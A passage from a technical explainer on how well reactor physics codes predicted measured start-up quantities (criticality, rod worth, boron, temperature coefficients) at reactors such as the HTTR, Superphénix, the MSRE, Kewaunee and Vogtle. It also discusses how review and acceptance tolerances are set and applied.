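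The *AP1000 Design Control Document* requires approved methods for the nuclear design, and any improvement to them must be based on methods that the NRC has approved. It supports its calculations of the power distribution with about 1,000 flux maps, which are surveys of the neutron level made with detectors inside working cores. Calculated and measured peak power agree closely, but the designers still add an allowance for uncertainty to the calculated value.

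The flux maps came from conditions "very similar to those expected" in the new plant. The method depends on that similarity, because a bias and a spread describe only the cores they were calculated from.

### Predictions made before and after the measurement

In a reload start-up, the engineers fix the predictions before the operators begin the tests, so the predictions are blind. Surry's predicted boron concentration was off by 1 ppm. The method is not reliably that accurate, so luck played a part. The error in Surry's predicted temperature coefficient was 28% of the measured value, but this percentage is large only because the measured value was close to zero.

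The BEAVRS comparison is not blind, because the measurements from the plant's first cycle have been public since 2013. *Verification and Validation of the VANGARD Pinwise Nodal Code* (Jeon and Kochunas, 2026) reports good agreement with the BEAVRS values for boron, rod worth and temperature coefficient, but that comparison was not blind either. Such comparisons can show that a code can reproduce a real core, but they are weaker evidence of how it will do on the next one, even when everyone is honest. Horelik and colleagues warn that their document does not contain all the necessary data, so analysts have to make their own judgements and assumptions. An analyst will go back over those choices after finding a gap of 40 ppm, but probably not after finding a gap of 5 ppm.

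Going back is often right. An early version of the BEAVRS description gave the temperature at hot zero power as 560 K instead of 560°F, which is about 6°C higher. Until October 2016, the description also gave one boron concentration in the second cycle as 1,237 ppm instead of 1,273 ppm, apparently because someone had swapped two digits. That 36 ppm error is larger than any difference in the table above. Anyone who adjusted a model to match the earlier figure made its prediction less accurate.

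### Japan's HTTR: three columns short

The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) is a small helium-cooled reactor that produces 30 megawatts of heat. Its core consists of 30 columns of hexagonal graphite blocks, which slow the neutrons. The fuel is coated grains less than a millimetre across, embedded in rods inside the blocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Evaluation of High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor Performance* (2003) gives two reasons why such a core is hard to calculate. Neutrons stream away along the empty channels, and the fuel is "doubly heterogeneous", which means a code has to average over grains within a rod and then over rods within a block.

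The operators filled the fuel positions with dummy graphite blocks and then replaced them with fuel, one column at a time, from the outside inwards. The first critical core was therefore a thin ring of fuel around a graphite centre. Bays and colleagues report a prediction of 16 ± 1 columns for first criticality, from both a Monte Carlo code and the design codes. Raepsaet and colleagues report the Japanese predictions as 16 from the Monte Carlo code and 14 from the diffusion calculation. The trade journal NEI Magazine reported at the time that the operators had expected 17. The reactor went critical on 10 November 1998 with 19 columns.

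The European laboratories did no better in what they call their pre-test calculations. Their diffusion codes gave 10 to 16 columns, and their Monte Carlo codes gave 17.

With 18 columns the real core was barely subcritical, but the French Monte Carlo code gave k = 1.0171 for the same core, or about 1,700 pcm above critical, with a stated uncertainty of 90 pcm. The error was therefore at least 19 times the stated uncertainty and about ten times the largest error in the BEAVRS table. As in the BEAVRS calculation, the stated uncertainty included only the error from randomly sampling neutrons.

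The reactor was in no danger, because it was less reactive than predicted and the loading procedure does not depend on the prediction being right. In a subcritical core with a neutron source, the neutron level settles at a value roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its inverse falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Operators plot the inverse of the count rate after each addition of fuel and extend the line to estimate how much fuel will bring it to zero. At the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee, the plot showed after four large additions that the core was within 0.8 kg of the critical amount of uranium-235. The operators continued with capsules of 85 grams each, and the reactor went critical with the eighth.

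### What the HTTR analysts found afterwards

The graphite accounted for some of the missing reactivity. When the Japanese laboratory measured some of the dummy blocks again, it found 3.10 ppm of boron instead of 2.49. The revised description also included aluminium in the holders of the temporary detectors and air, which contains the neutron absorber nitrogen, in the pores of the graphite. These corrections lowered the calculated k by about 0.009. Part of the error thus came from objects that the finished core would not contain, since fuel later replaced all the dummy blocks in the centre.

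The rest came from simplifications in the codes. The graphite blocks hold rods of burnable poison, a solid neutron absorber that is used up during operation. Each rod is a stack of boron carbide pellets and graphite discs. The outer part of a pellet shields the boron inside it. A code that treats the stack as a uniform mixture leaves out this shielding and overestimates absorption. A code that spreads the poison across the entire block underestimates how many neutrons the rods absorb.

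Raepsaet and colleagues list what happened to the German diffusion calculation as the analysts corrected one point after another:

| Correction | Change in k |
|---|---|
| Detailed structure of the fuel block | −0.043 |
| Finer division of neutron energies | +0.035 |
| Separate layers in the poison rods | +0.0068 |
| Stronger neutron streaming | −0.0075 |
| Revised data on impurities and air | −0.009 |
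| Sum | −0.0177 |

The corrections reduced the error with 19 columns from 0.0287 to 0.0111, but the absolute values of the individual changes add up to about 0.1, nearly six times their net effect. The original model had been far less accurate than its result suggested, because its two largest errors mostly cancelled. Correcting only the structure of the fuel block would have moved the calculated k from too high to too low, and correcting only the energy groups would have more than doubled the error. Raepsaet and colleagues similarly observe that a model that neglects both the poison rods and the streaming gives a result close to that of a model that includes both.

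Errors can cancel in this way harmlessly for years in a family of similar cores, and the measured bias corrects for any remaining error. A new design changes the separate errors by different amounts, so the old bias no longer applies. In the thin ring, every fuel block stood near graphite, so the assumption that each block has endless identical neighbours failed for the entire core. The prediction errors generally became smaller as the operators added columns and the ring filled in, which fits this explanation.

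The prediction of 16 ± 1 failed for two reasons. The ±1 could not account for boron that nobody knew was there, and there was no record of earlier thin-ring cores from which to estimate the effect of the geometry. An error bar built from known uncertainties is a lower limit on the real uncertainty. In a familiar core, engineers can check that limit against the spread of past results, but they had no comparable results for the first HTTR core.

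Bays and colleagues give the revised prediction as 18 ± 1 columns. That range includes the actual number, 19, but the revision was made after the result was known. Even with every correction, the best European calculations gave k of about 1.008 for 18 columns, although the real core was subcritical at that point. For the full core of 30 columns, the corrected calculations lie well within the measurement's uncertainty, but that uncertainty was at least 3,300 pcm, so the agreement is weak evidence that the calculations are accurate.

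Other predictions for the HTTR varied in accuracy. The calculated excess reactivity was within about 3% of the measured value, and the rod worth within about 9%. The calculated temperature coefficient agreed with the measured one only when the average coolant temperature was above 400°C. At one end of its range, the calculated value was −2.5 pcm per °C and the measured value was −10.

### Superphénix: a misprint and a real error

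Superphénix, in France, was the largest fast reactor ever built, with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts. A fast reactor does not slow its neutrons down, and this one used liquid sodium to carry away the heat. Bays and colleagues state that the minimum critical loading "was predicted to be 236±5", while the actual figure was 321.5 ± 0.5. That would be a very large error for a core with 364 fuel assemblies.

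The figure of 236 is almost certainly a misprint for 326. A prediction of 326 ± 5 would just include the measured 321.5, and the engineers who loaded the core reported that the results agreed well with the values calculated beforehand. The only problem Bays and colleagues mention is that the codes needed some improvement for the partly loaded first critical core. The loading of Superphénix is therefore evidence more for than against engineers' ability to predict an unusual core.

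The calculations, however, overestimated the worth of the control rods by about 10%, so the rods were weaker than the designers had intended. An error in this direction reduces the shutdown margin, and the programme set up a task force to address it. In *Measurement and Predictions of Control Rod Worth*, Gauthier, Cabrillat and colleagues (1990) compared the calculations made before the experiments with the results and found that a new calculation method agreed better with them.

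The engineers changed their codes to use "transport-equivalent" cross-sections, which make a simple diffusion calculation reproduce the result of a more detailed treatment of the rods. They also adjusted the nuclear data. Bays and colleagues describe the combined result as calibrating the calculated values to the measured ones. The first change deserves more confidence because it corrects a known fault in the treatment of the rods, and it should help with any similar reactor. A change to the nuclear data that makes the calculated and measured values agree in one core may have corrected the data, or it may have compensated for an error elsewhere. Finding out which would require a blind prediction for another core, and nobody has built another fast reactor of that size.

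The rod error also made the calculated power distribution wrong until the engineers applied correction factors derived from the experiments. After that, calculated and measured reaction rates agreed to within 2 or 3%. The calculated and measured reactivity coefficients agreed reasonably well only when allowing for a 20–30% uncertainty in the calculated values. The engineers had also measured these coefficients against the worth of a control rod, which the codes predicted badly.

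### Fort St. Vrain and the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment

Predictions for Fort St. Vrain, in Colorado, were mostly close even though its design was unfamiliar. It was a helium-cooled reactor with graphite blocks and coated fuel grains, like the HTTR, but with a heat output of 842 megawatts. When it went critical, the calculated k was within 0.1%, or about 100 pcm, of the measured value. The shutdown margin was within 3% and the temperature coefficient within 4%. The largest disagreement among the four groups of control rods was up to 12%, but that group was weak and rounding may account for much of the gap.

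The better result may be partly due to how the operators loaded the core. They put temporary boron carbide absorbers into some of the control rod channels, which kept the core subcritical until all the fuel was in. Fort St. Vrain therefore first became critical as a complete core, and nobody had to predict k for a thin ring. The largest disagreement, up to 18%, was in how the power was shared among parts of the core. The engineers had inferred the power from the temperature of the helium, and they attributed the differences to measurement errors caused by the position of the thermocouples and a flow of cool helium on the north side.

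The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment was stranger still. Its fuel was uranium dissolved in a molten salt, which the operators pumped through a graphite core and around an external loop. It first went critical on 1 June 1965. These are the results in the comparison by Bays and colleagues:

| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Critical uranium concentration (grams per litre) | 33.06 | 32.85 ± 0.30 |
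| Worth of one control rod (pcm) | 2,110 | 2,260 ± 60 |
| Worth of all three rods (pcm) | 5,460 | 5,590 ± 160 |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient (pcm per °F) | −8.1 | −7.3 |
| Reactivity lost when the fuel circulates (pcm) | 222 | 212 ± 4 |

The error in the uranium concentration is 0.6%. A 1% change in concentration altered reactivity by about 220 pcm, so the error amounts to roughly 140 pcm, which is comparable to the errors for an ordinary pressurized water reactor. The liquid fuel probably helped, because it has the same composition everywhere and no assemblies for a code to average over.

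The predicted value in the last row was revised after the measurement was known. When the salt circulates, it carries some of the delayed-neutron precursors out of the core, and the chain reaction loses their neutrons. The first calculation put this loss at 300 pcm, which is 42% more than the measured value. The physicists then included delayed neutrons released in the spaces just above and below the graphite, and got 222 pcm. The extended calculation models the physics better, and the correction has a clear cause, but a reader who sees only the table would conclude that the original prediction was within 5%.

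In 1968 the operators replaced the uranium-235 with uranium-233, an isotope that had never fuelled a reactor capable of producing substantial power. Engel and Prince (1972) report in *Zero-Power Experiments with 233U in the MSRE* that the critical loading was 1.9 ± 1% lower than calculated. The figures in the later survey by Bays and colleagues imply a difference of 1.0%. The rod worths, the temperature coefficient and the effect of uranium concentration were all within 7% of their predicted values.

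Engel and Prince could not use these results to improve the nuclear data for uranium-233. Fission products from the earlier operation remained in the salt, and nobody knew the exact state of the reactor. The calculated values also depended strongly on how the code treated neutron leakage, which was also one of the weak points at the HTTR. A difference of 1 or 2% could therefore have come from the data, the leakage calculation or the old salt, and the experiment could not separate these causes.

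### Critical assemblies

Before engineers build a new design, they can gain experience with it in a zero-power critical assembly, a reactor that produces almost no heat. It therefore needs no real cooling system, and people can take it apart and rearrange it. Physicists build a mock-up of the planned core, or of its difficult parts, and measure the same quantities they will later measure in the power reactor.

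The results serve partly to validate the design code and partly to correct its predictions directly. If the code makes the same relative error in the mock-up as in the real core, engineers can remove it by scaling:

predicted worth = calculated worth × (measured worth in mock-up / calculated worth in mock-up)

Engineers based the rod-worth predictions for the Fast Flux Test Facility, a sodium-cooled reactor in the United States, on measurements in such a mock-up. The designers of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, another American sodium-cooled reactor, also divided the start-up itself into steps, each changing only part of what had already been tested. They used a critical assembly to predict how the reactor would behave without its sodium, then used the results of that dry test to predict its behaviour with sodium. The minimum critical mass fell from 227.9 kg of uranium-235 in the dry core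 to 181.2 kg in the filled one.

The scaling works only if the mock-up resembles the real core in whatever causes the error. For the HTTR, physicists tested the design codes with low-enriched fuel in a critical assembly, a hexagonal stack of graphite blocks 2.4 metres across. These tests could not show how much boron was in the HTTR's own dummy blocks. Predictions for Superphénix drew on critical assemblies and two smaller French fast reactors, with heat outputs of 40 and 560 megawatts, but the predicted rod worths were still 10% off. Moving a rod distorts the neutron distribution much more in a core as large as Superphénix's than in a small one, so experience with small cores may not apply.

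Assemblies also help physicists find out why a code is wrong, because they can change one suspected cause at a time and measure the effect. At VENUS-F, a zero-power reactor in Belgium, models and measurements had disagreed several times, especially where more of the neutrons had intermediate energies. *The CoRREx neutron spectrum filtering campaign at VENUS-F for calculation-to-experiment discrepancy interpretation* describes how physicists loaded boron carbide filters of different thicknesses to test whether those neutrons were responsible. The HTTR analysts had to separate the causes of their discrepancy by calculation alone.

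## How are the tolerances set, and what happens when a result falls outside them?

A code's bias and spread measure how far its predictions usually miss. The size of miss a plant can accept also depends on the assumptions about the core in its safety analysis, so plants use two kinds of tolerance. ISO 18077 (2022), the international version of the American Nuclear Society's standard, defines a review criterion as a difference that would suggest a problem with the core, the measurement or the prediction. An acceptance criterion comes from an assumption in the safety analysis or from the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the plant's licence.

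### One plant's criteria

Kewaunee was a pressurized water reactor in Wisconsin with 121 fuel assemblies. Its criteria appear in *Acceptance and Review Criteria for Reactor Tests* (1982), a one-page table that the NRC's archive dates to 6 August 1982:

| Quantity | Review criterion | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rod drop time | consistent with past results | at most 1.8 seconds |
| Reactivity computer | within 2% | none |
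| Critical boron concentration, all rods out | within 50 ppm | within 100 ppm |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | within 3 pcm per °F | negative in the operating range |
| Worth of a single bank | within 15% | none |
| Worth of the reference bank in rod swap | within 10% | none |
| Total worth of the measured banks | within 10% | less than 10% below prediction |
| Difference between matching detector positions | below 10% at zero power, 6% at high power | power distribution limits, at high power only |
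| Spread of differences between measured and predicted detector readings | below 5% | same |
| Imbalance between quarters of the core | below 4% at zero power, 2% at high power | same |

The last three rows come from flux maps and have no acceptance criterion at zero power. *Reactor Test Program, Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant* (Wisconsin Public Service Corporation, 1982) explains that there is none because the neutron distribution is hard to predict when the core is too cool for heat to affect it.

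At 8 pcm per ppm, the two boron limits correspond to 400 and 800 pcm. The rod limits are similar in size, since 10% of the banks' total worth at Kewaunee was a little under 500 pcm.

### Why some limits have only one side

Most review criteria apply in both directions because they test the calculation. A bank 20% stronger than predicted is as much a sign of an error as one 20% weaker. The acceptance criterion for total rod worth sets only a minimum, because stronger rods shut the reactor down with a larger margin. Similarly, the temperature coefficient must be negative, but the table sets no limit on how negative, and rods have a maximum drop time but no minimum.

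Boron has a two-sided limit at both levels because a result too far above or below the prediction may mean that the accident calculations describe a different core from the one in the vessel.

Which direction of error is dangerous can also depend on the accident. A strong rod helps shut the reactor down, but if its housing breaks and water pressure ejects it, the core suddenly gains reactivity equal to the rod's whole worth. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* therefore also limits the maximum worth of the rods, so that an ejection cannot rupture the cooling system.

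A measurement exceeded a limit of this kind on 21 September 1974. According to the archive entry for the NRC's *Nonroutine Rept 1* (2024), operators measured an ejected rod worth of 1.24%, or 1,240 pcm, during zero-power tests, which was above the limit for normal operation. The plant was probably Rancho Seco in California, because its supplier wrote to the regulator three months later about a similar measurement there. The letter accompanied Babcock & Wilcox's *Report of Ejected Rod Worth Testing* (1974) and promised corrective actions at each affected plant. The report also covered two units at another plant, Oconee, so the start-up test had revealed a problem that mattered beyond the core under test.

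### Where the 10% for rod worth comes from

The tolerance on total rod worth follows from the calculation of the shutdown margin. Take an invented core whose rods are worth 6,000 pcm with the most effective rod stuck out. The analysts deduct 10% in case the code has overestimated the rods. They also deduct 3,000 pcm for the reactivity that the rods must offset when power falls and the fuel cools:

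6,000 − 600 − 3,000 = 2,400 pcm

If the rods turn out 8% weaker than predicted, the real margin is 5,520 − 3,000 = 2,520 pcm, so the safety analysis still holds. If they are 14% weaker, the margin is 2,160 pcm, which is less than the analysis assumed. The reactor might still shut down safely, since the legally required margin may be only 1,000 or 2,000 pcm. But the shortfall exceeds the 10% allowance, so the analysts have to redo the calculation before anyone can rely on it.

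The same sum appears in Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's *Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant Cycle 8 Startup Report* (1982), with an allowance of 10%. By the time of Nuclear Management Company's *Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant Startup Report Cycle 25* (2002), the allowance was 5%. All values are in pcm:

| | 1982, start of cycle | 1982, end of cycle | 2001 core, end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod worth, most effective rod stuck out | 5,586 | 6,023 | 5,265 |
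| Allowance | 559 | 602 | 263 |
| Reactivity to offset | 2,144 | 2,875 | 2,938 |
| Shutdown margin | 2,883 | 2,546 | 2,064 |
| Required margin | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The 2001 core needed the smaller allowance, because deducting 10% would have left a margin of about 1,800 pcm at the end of the cycle, too little to meet the requirement. The acceptance criterion had tightened to match, so the measured total could be at most 5% below the prediction or 10% above it. The measured total was 8.4% above. A utility that trusts its code more can run a core with less margin, but it must show at every start-up that the code's predictions are accurate enough to justify this.

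The shutdown margin calculation uses the worth of all the rods inserted together, but operators measure the banks one at a time. In 1982, the predicted worths of the six banks added up to 4,747 pcm, while the predicted worth of all the rods together was 6,593 pcm. The two totals need not agree, because banks affect each other, as the rod swap corrections showed. The 10% comparison supports the shutdown margin only if the code's relative error is about the same for individual banks as for all the rods together.

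### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose that errors in predicted bank worth are normally distributed, with no bias and a standard deviation of 5%. The 15% limit is three standard deviations from the mean, so about 0.3% of sound banks will fall outside it. For a plant that measures six banks with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973⁶, or 1.6%, which is about one start-up in 60. A 10% limit would raise that chance to 24%, and engineers who had to investigate false alarms in about a quarter of start-ups would soon stop taking the investigations seriously.

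The wider limit misses more faults. If a fault makes a bank 10% weaker, on top of the usual errors, the result will exceed the 15% limit only 16% of the time, and the 10% limit half the time.

The false-alarm rate for the total worth depends on whether the banks' errors are related. If six equal banks had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5%, the errors would partly cancel and the total would have a standard deviation of only 5% / √6, or about 2%. A shortfall of 10% would then be nearly five standard deviations below the prediction and would almost never happen by chance. If all six banks instead shared a single error with a standard deviation of 5%, the total would be more than 10% low in 2.3% of start-ups. Rod swap ties every bank to one measurement of the reference bank, so the errors are partly shared and the true rate lies somewhere between these two rates.

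Bias in the prediction can greatly increase the share of sound cores that fail the test. If the boron prediction has a spread of 20 ppm and no bias, about 1.2% of sound cores fall outside the 50 ppm limit. That share rises to 16% if the code also predicts 30 ppm too much on average.

### Results from Waterford and Vogtle

At Waterford 3 in Louisiana, the predicted boron concentration was 1,194 ppm and the measured value was 1,206 ppm, according to Entergy's *Waterford 3's Startup and Power Escalation Report for Cycle 16* (2008). The 12 ppm difference was only about a quarter of Kewaunee's review limit, even though 100 of the core's 217 assemblies were of a new design.

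Rod worths are usually less tidy. These come from Georgia Power's *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit Number 1, Cycle 4 Startup Test Report* (1992), on a start-up in November 1991. Operators measured shutdown bank B by dilution and the other eight by rod swap:

| Bank | Predicted (pcm) | Measured (pcm) | Difference | Review limit (pcm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | 337 | 267.5 | −20.6% | ±100 |
| Control B | 733 | 717.8 | −2.1% | ±110 |
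| Control C | 845 | 768.8 | −9.0% | ±127 |
| Control D | 483 | 459.0 | −5.0% | ±100 |
| Shutdown A | 210 | 207.2 | −1.3% | ±100 |
| Shutdown B (reference) | 940 | 896.0 | −4.7% | ±94 |
| Shutdown C | 435 | 423.9 | −2.6% | ±100 |
| Shutdown D | 436 | 429.5 | −1.5% | ±100 |
| Shutdown E | 490 | 434.7 | −11.3% | ±100 |
| All banks | 4,909 | 4,604.4 | −6.2% | ±491 |

For every bank except the reference bank, the limit is 15% of its predicted worth or 100 pcm, whichever is larger. A percentage alone would be too strict for weak banks. For shutdown bank A, it would allow a difference of only 32 pcm, and small errors in the reference bank's position could account for much of that. Control bank A's measured worth differed from the prediction by more than a fifth, but it passed because the difference was only 70 pcm.

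Six months after that miss, the other Vogtle unit started up with a different core, and its control bank A measured 209.2 pcm against a prediction of 268 pcm, a shortfall of 21.9%. Two misses of the same size and direction, in two cores of the same type, are hard to explain by chance alone and suggest that the calculation overestimated this bank's worth. Each result met its review criterion, so neither start-up on its own gave the engineers a reason to investigate. The pattern is visible only when the results are compared, and ISO 18077 recommends comparing results with earlier cycles and sister plants.

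### Following up a mismatch

When a result at Kewaunee exceeded a review criterion, the engineers checked the data for processing mistakes and the prediction for faults in the logic of its calculation. They had to present their findings to the plant's operations review committee before power reached 100%. If a low-power test result exceeded an acceptance criterion, the committee had to see the review before power passed 5%. The plant also had to verify that the shutdown margin was adequate before power could go above 5%.

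If the rod swap results failed, Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's test programme required operators to measure the remaining control banks and one of the two shutdown banks by dilution. Dilution does not depend on the reference bank, so it can show whether the swap itself caused the failure.

ISO 18077 is stricter about timing than the Kewaunee programme was. It requires engineers to resolve a failed criterion of either kind before raising power to the next level. They should check the test conditions, confirm the result by repeating the measurement or using another method, and inform the organization that designed the core. According to the standard, passing or failing one criterion is not enough to determine whether a core is sound. Most real problems affect several results, so engineers should consider all the results together.

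Before power passed 30%, the Waterford engineers compared the power of assemblies in matching positions, which should be nearly equal if all the fuel is in the right place. Each assembly had to be within 10% of its group's average. One was 13.9% low, which could have meant that the wrong assembly was in that position, but the design explained the mismatch.

The cause was in the loading plan. That position held an older type of assembly than its counterparts, so the group was never symmetric. The predictions written for the start-up gave relative powers of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.52 for the three measured positions. From these, Entergy worked out the deviations that the engineers should have expected:

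| Position | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | +8.3% | +5.8% |
| 181 | −16.7% | −13.9% |
| 193 | +8.3% | +8.1% |

This explanation is convincing because the predicted powers predate the measurement and account for the size of the deviation in all three positions. The test had compared assemblies that were intentionally different. The 2022 edition of ISO 18077 adds a footnote on cores that are asymmetric by design.

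In 1978, Kewaunee used rod swap for its fourth cycle. The utility and Westinghouse made predictions and processed the data separately. The utility's predictions met the acceptance criteria, while Westinghouse's agreed less well with the measurements. After this mismatch, Westinghouse repeated its analysis and found an error in its own work. It later sent the NRC a new description of the method.

Having two sets of predictions made the error easier to locate. With only the Westinghouse predictions, the engineers would have had to consider problems with the rods, the instruments and the calculation. Because the utility's predictions matched the measurements, a problem with the rods or instruments was much less likely. The start-up tests had revealed a mistake in the Westinghouse calculation, and the core was fine.

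Plants check single banks as well as the total because errors in individual banks can cancel out. In the utility's final figures for that start-up, the measured total was 4,778 pcm, within 0.2% of the predicted 4,771. But control bank B measured 694 pcm, nearly 13% less than the predicted 796, while the other banks together measured higher than predicted.

### Four narrow passes

When Kewaunee started its eighth cycle in May 1982, the measured boron concentration was 1,370 ppm against a prediction of 1,374, well within the criterion. Operators had trouble measuring the reference bank, partly because defective fuses kept shutting the reactor down. They also could not clearly establish a range of neutron levels over which the reactivity computer gave the same reactivity. They measured the bank several times, and only some of the results met the 10% review criterion.

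The review committee recommended averaging the two smallest values. That was the cautious choice for the shutdown margin, since it made the rods look weaker. The results then came out as follows:

| Quantity | Difference from prediction | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference bank | −9.6% | 10% |
| Control bank D | −15.0% | 15% |
| All banks | −9.3% | 10% |
| Temperature coefficient, during warming | +2.8 pcm per °F | 3 pcm per °F |

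The measured worth of Bank D was 108 pcm below the predicted 719 pcm, a difference of 15.02% before rounding. Wisconsin Public Service Corporation counted all of these criteria as met and made no further measurements or calculations of rod worth.

The committee had evidence that the rods were stronger than the reactivity computer indicated. Inserting the reference bank lowered the critical boron concentration by 125 ppm, 5% more than the predicted 119 ppm. In each swap, the reference bank settled within ten steps of its predicted position, on a range of 228 steps. Neither observation fits well with a bank almost 10% weaker than predicted.

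A fault in the reactivity computer's signal would explain the pattern better. The rod worths and the temperature coefficient both came from the computer, and both were smaller than predicted. The boron samples, which did not depend on it, showed no shortfall. A background current like the one Blake found in other start-ups could explain both the low values and their variation with neutron level. This is a guess from the published figures, and other causes could produce the same pattern. Because every result was just inside its limit, nobody was required to find the cause. Checking each result only against its own limit would miss the pattern across all four.

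### When the limit moves

The same start-up did exceed one review criterion. Detector readings from matching positions were supposed to differ by no more than 5% at low power and 3% in steady operation, but the largest differences were 9.0% and about 6%, respectively. The committee discussed the differences at several meetings and compared the readings with the plant's records. Similar differences between the same positions had appeared in earlier cycles, so the committee concluded that nothing was wrong with the core.

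A July 1982 revision of the test programme then doubled both limits, to 10% and 6%, and tightened the low-power limit on imbalance between quarters of the core from 5% to 4%. The August table corrects the July revision, which had changed the limits in its text but left the old ones in its table.

There was a fair case for the change. The plant had chosen 3% because its past readings seldom differed by more, and if the records no longer supported that figure, keeping it would only have produced false alarms. But the new limits were barely wider than the results that had just failed the old ones, and some of the steady readings, at 6.0 to 6.2%, would not strictly have met the new limit either. A lasting detector fault would also have produced similar differences in earlier cycles, so the comparison with the records was weak evidence that the measurements were accurate, though it was good evidence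 against a new fault in the core.

Vogtle's boron criterion also changed. At unit 1 in November 1991, the measured concentration was 2,112 ppm, 54 ppm below the prediction of 2,166. It passed only because Westinghouse had recommended revised limits of 50 ppm above and 70 ppm below the prediction, to reflect the high boron concentrations that longer cycles require. At unit 2 in May 1992, the measured concentration was 2,091 ppm, 85 ppm below the prediction of 2,176. According to Georgia Power's *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit 2, Cycle 3 Startup Test Report* (1992), the engineers had expected this core to miss the usual criterion. Westinghouse reviewed the safety evaluation and found that it would remain valid with a limit of 134 ppm, provided that the other zero-power tests met their review criteria, which they did.

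The review settled the safety question, because 134 ppm corresponded to a limit in the technical specifications. It was less useful for the test's other purpose, which is to check that the core matches its design. If the engineers knew that the code predicted too much boron for such cores, they could have subtracted the expected error and kept a narrow limit around the corrected value. With the wide limit, a core that already ran 85 ppm low could have had a further error of almost 50 ppm and still passed.

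### The 1% limit and re-anchoring

Vogtle's 134 ppm comes from a common limit, which requires measured and predicted core reactivity to agree within 1% (1,000 pcm, or about 100 ppm of boron at many plants). The NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.2, Core Reactivity* (2015) gives the AP1000 version and explains that the figure is based on engineering judgement. A 1% deviation is larger than expected in normal operation and is unlikely to come from measurement errors alone.

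Operators check the core against the limit before power operation begins after each refuelling, and later about once a month. If the core exceeds the limit, plant staff have seven days to re-evaluate the design and the safety analysis, show that the core is acceptable and set any restrictions it needs. Otherwise, operators must make the reactor subcritical within another six hours. The plant is allowed seven days because a serious accident is unlikely in that time.

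After the start-up, engineers may shift the predicted curve of boron concentration over the cycle to match the measured value. They usually do this once the plant has reached full power, and no later than the first 60 days' worth of full-power operation. If a core starts 30 ppm below its prediction, they lower the rest of the curve accordingly. A later deviation then points to something that has changed since, such as fuel burning up differently from the calculation, which the original offset would otherwise obscure.

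The 1% limit then applies to the shifted curve, which counts as the new prediction. Suppose a core starts 85 ppm below the prediction, as at Vogtle, and the engineers shift the curve to match. With a limit of 100 ppm, the concentration could later fall to 185 ppm below the original prediction without breaking the rule. The NRC's text allows the first shift only if measurement and prediction already agree reasonably well, so the procedure should not conceal a gross error, though it can conceal a moderate one.

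After a later deviation, the engineers may shift the curve again once they have found the cause and judged the core acceptable. What they must do before shifting it depends on the cause. If the core was not in the assumed condition when the operators took the water sample, the engineers only need to recalculate the prediction for the actual condition. If the core has physically changed, they must evaluate the change and correct it where possible. If the calculation was wrong, they must revise the model. Shifting the curve without taking the required step would make the numbers agree but leave the fault in place. Engineers also need to keep the original predictions to detect a code that is consistently too high or too low, because re-anchoring makes every cycle appear to start with no error.

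## Which faults do the tests catch, and when can a measurement be dropped?

Operators at several American plants no longer measure rod worth or the temperature coefficient at hot zero power after most refuellings. They follow the Startup Test Activity Reduction programme (STAR), which the NRC approved in January 2005 for a group of reactors designed by Combustion Engineering. To justify the programme, engineers had to work out what each start-up test was for, and they searched the industry's incident reports to see how past faults had been discovered.

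Palo Verde, a three-unit plant in Arizona, was not in that group. In *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station STAR Program Implementation Report* (2013), Westinghouse argues that the plant can use the programme too. The report supported an application to change the plant's licence, listed in the NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), so it presents the applicant's case. But most of its counts of past faults come from the NRC's review of the original programme.

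The engineers sorted possible problems into three classes. Design prediction problems are inaccuracies in the code's predictions of the core's properties when people use the code correctly. As-built problems, of which the engineers listed 19 kinds, are physical differences between the core and its design, or mistakes in using a sound code, such as entering the wrong input. Test performance problems are errors that testing itself causes.

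### How past faults came to light

In these reactors, a control rod is a set of thin absorber rods, called fingers, that hang from a common hub. The NRC's review gives the following counts for as-built problems:

| Problem | Cases | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel made incorrectly | 14 | 8 before shipment, 3 on arrival at the plant, 3 from the power distribution at power |
| Distorted control rod | 12 | 10 by inspection, 1 while inserting the rod, 1 while handling or moving it |
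| Rod not coupled to its drive | 8 | 4 by symmetry tests at zero power, 2 by tests at power, 2 by position indicators |
| Distorted fuel | 8 | 3 by timing rod drops, 2 while moving rods, 2 when rods tripped, 1 by inspecting a rod |
| Fuel in the wrong place | 5 | 1 by a quality check, 4 by tests at power |
| Deposits on the fuel | 5 | 5 by flux maps at power |
| Absorber lost from a rod | 4 | 2 by inspection, 1 while moving a rod, 1 while inserting rods at the end of a cycle |
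| Finger broken off a rod | 4 | 2 by inspection, 1 from the power distribution at power, 1 while moving a rod |
| Power distribution predicted wrongly | 1 | symmetry test at power |
| Too little shutdown margin | 1 | quality check of the core design |
| Rod made incorrectly | 1 | quality check during manufacture |

Inspections and quality checks caught 29 of these 63 cases, and moving or dropping rods caught another 12. Sixteen were found only when the reactor was producing power and detectors inside the core could measure how that power was distributed. Physics tests at zero power caught just four, all of them uncoupled rods.

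An uncoupled rod stays in the fuel while the operators believe they have withdrawn it. The zero-power symmetry test compares the worths of individual rods in matching positions. If a rod is uncoupled, moving its drive leaves reactivity unchanged, so the fault is obvious. The separate test that measures whole banks found none of the 63 faults.

The table leaves out one kind of problem that operators found at zero power. In 30 cases, the temperature coefficient of the water was outside its limit. A second search, covering the years after about 2002, found one more case. The NRC found no discrepancies in the calculated coefficients, so engineers could apparently have predicted these results without the measurement. For the remaining seven kinds of as-built problem, the review found no recorded cases that mattered for safety.

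The counts are a poor guide to how well the zero-power tests would work if the other checks failed. If an inspector finds a bent rod, it never reaches a physics test, and nobody can count the faults that went unnoticed. The search was also incomplete. It found no case of engineers misapplying a code when they predicted rod worth, yet at Kewaunee in 1978 a mismatch in the rod swap results led Westinghouse to find an error in its own analysis.

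### Why some faults barely show

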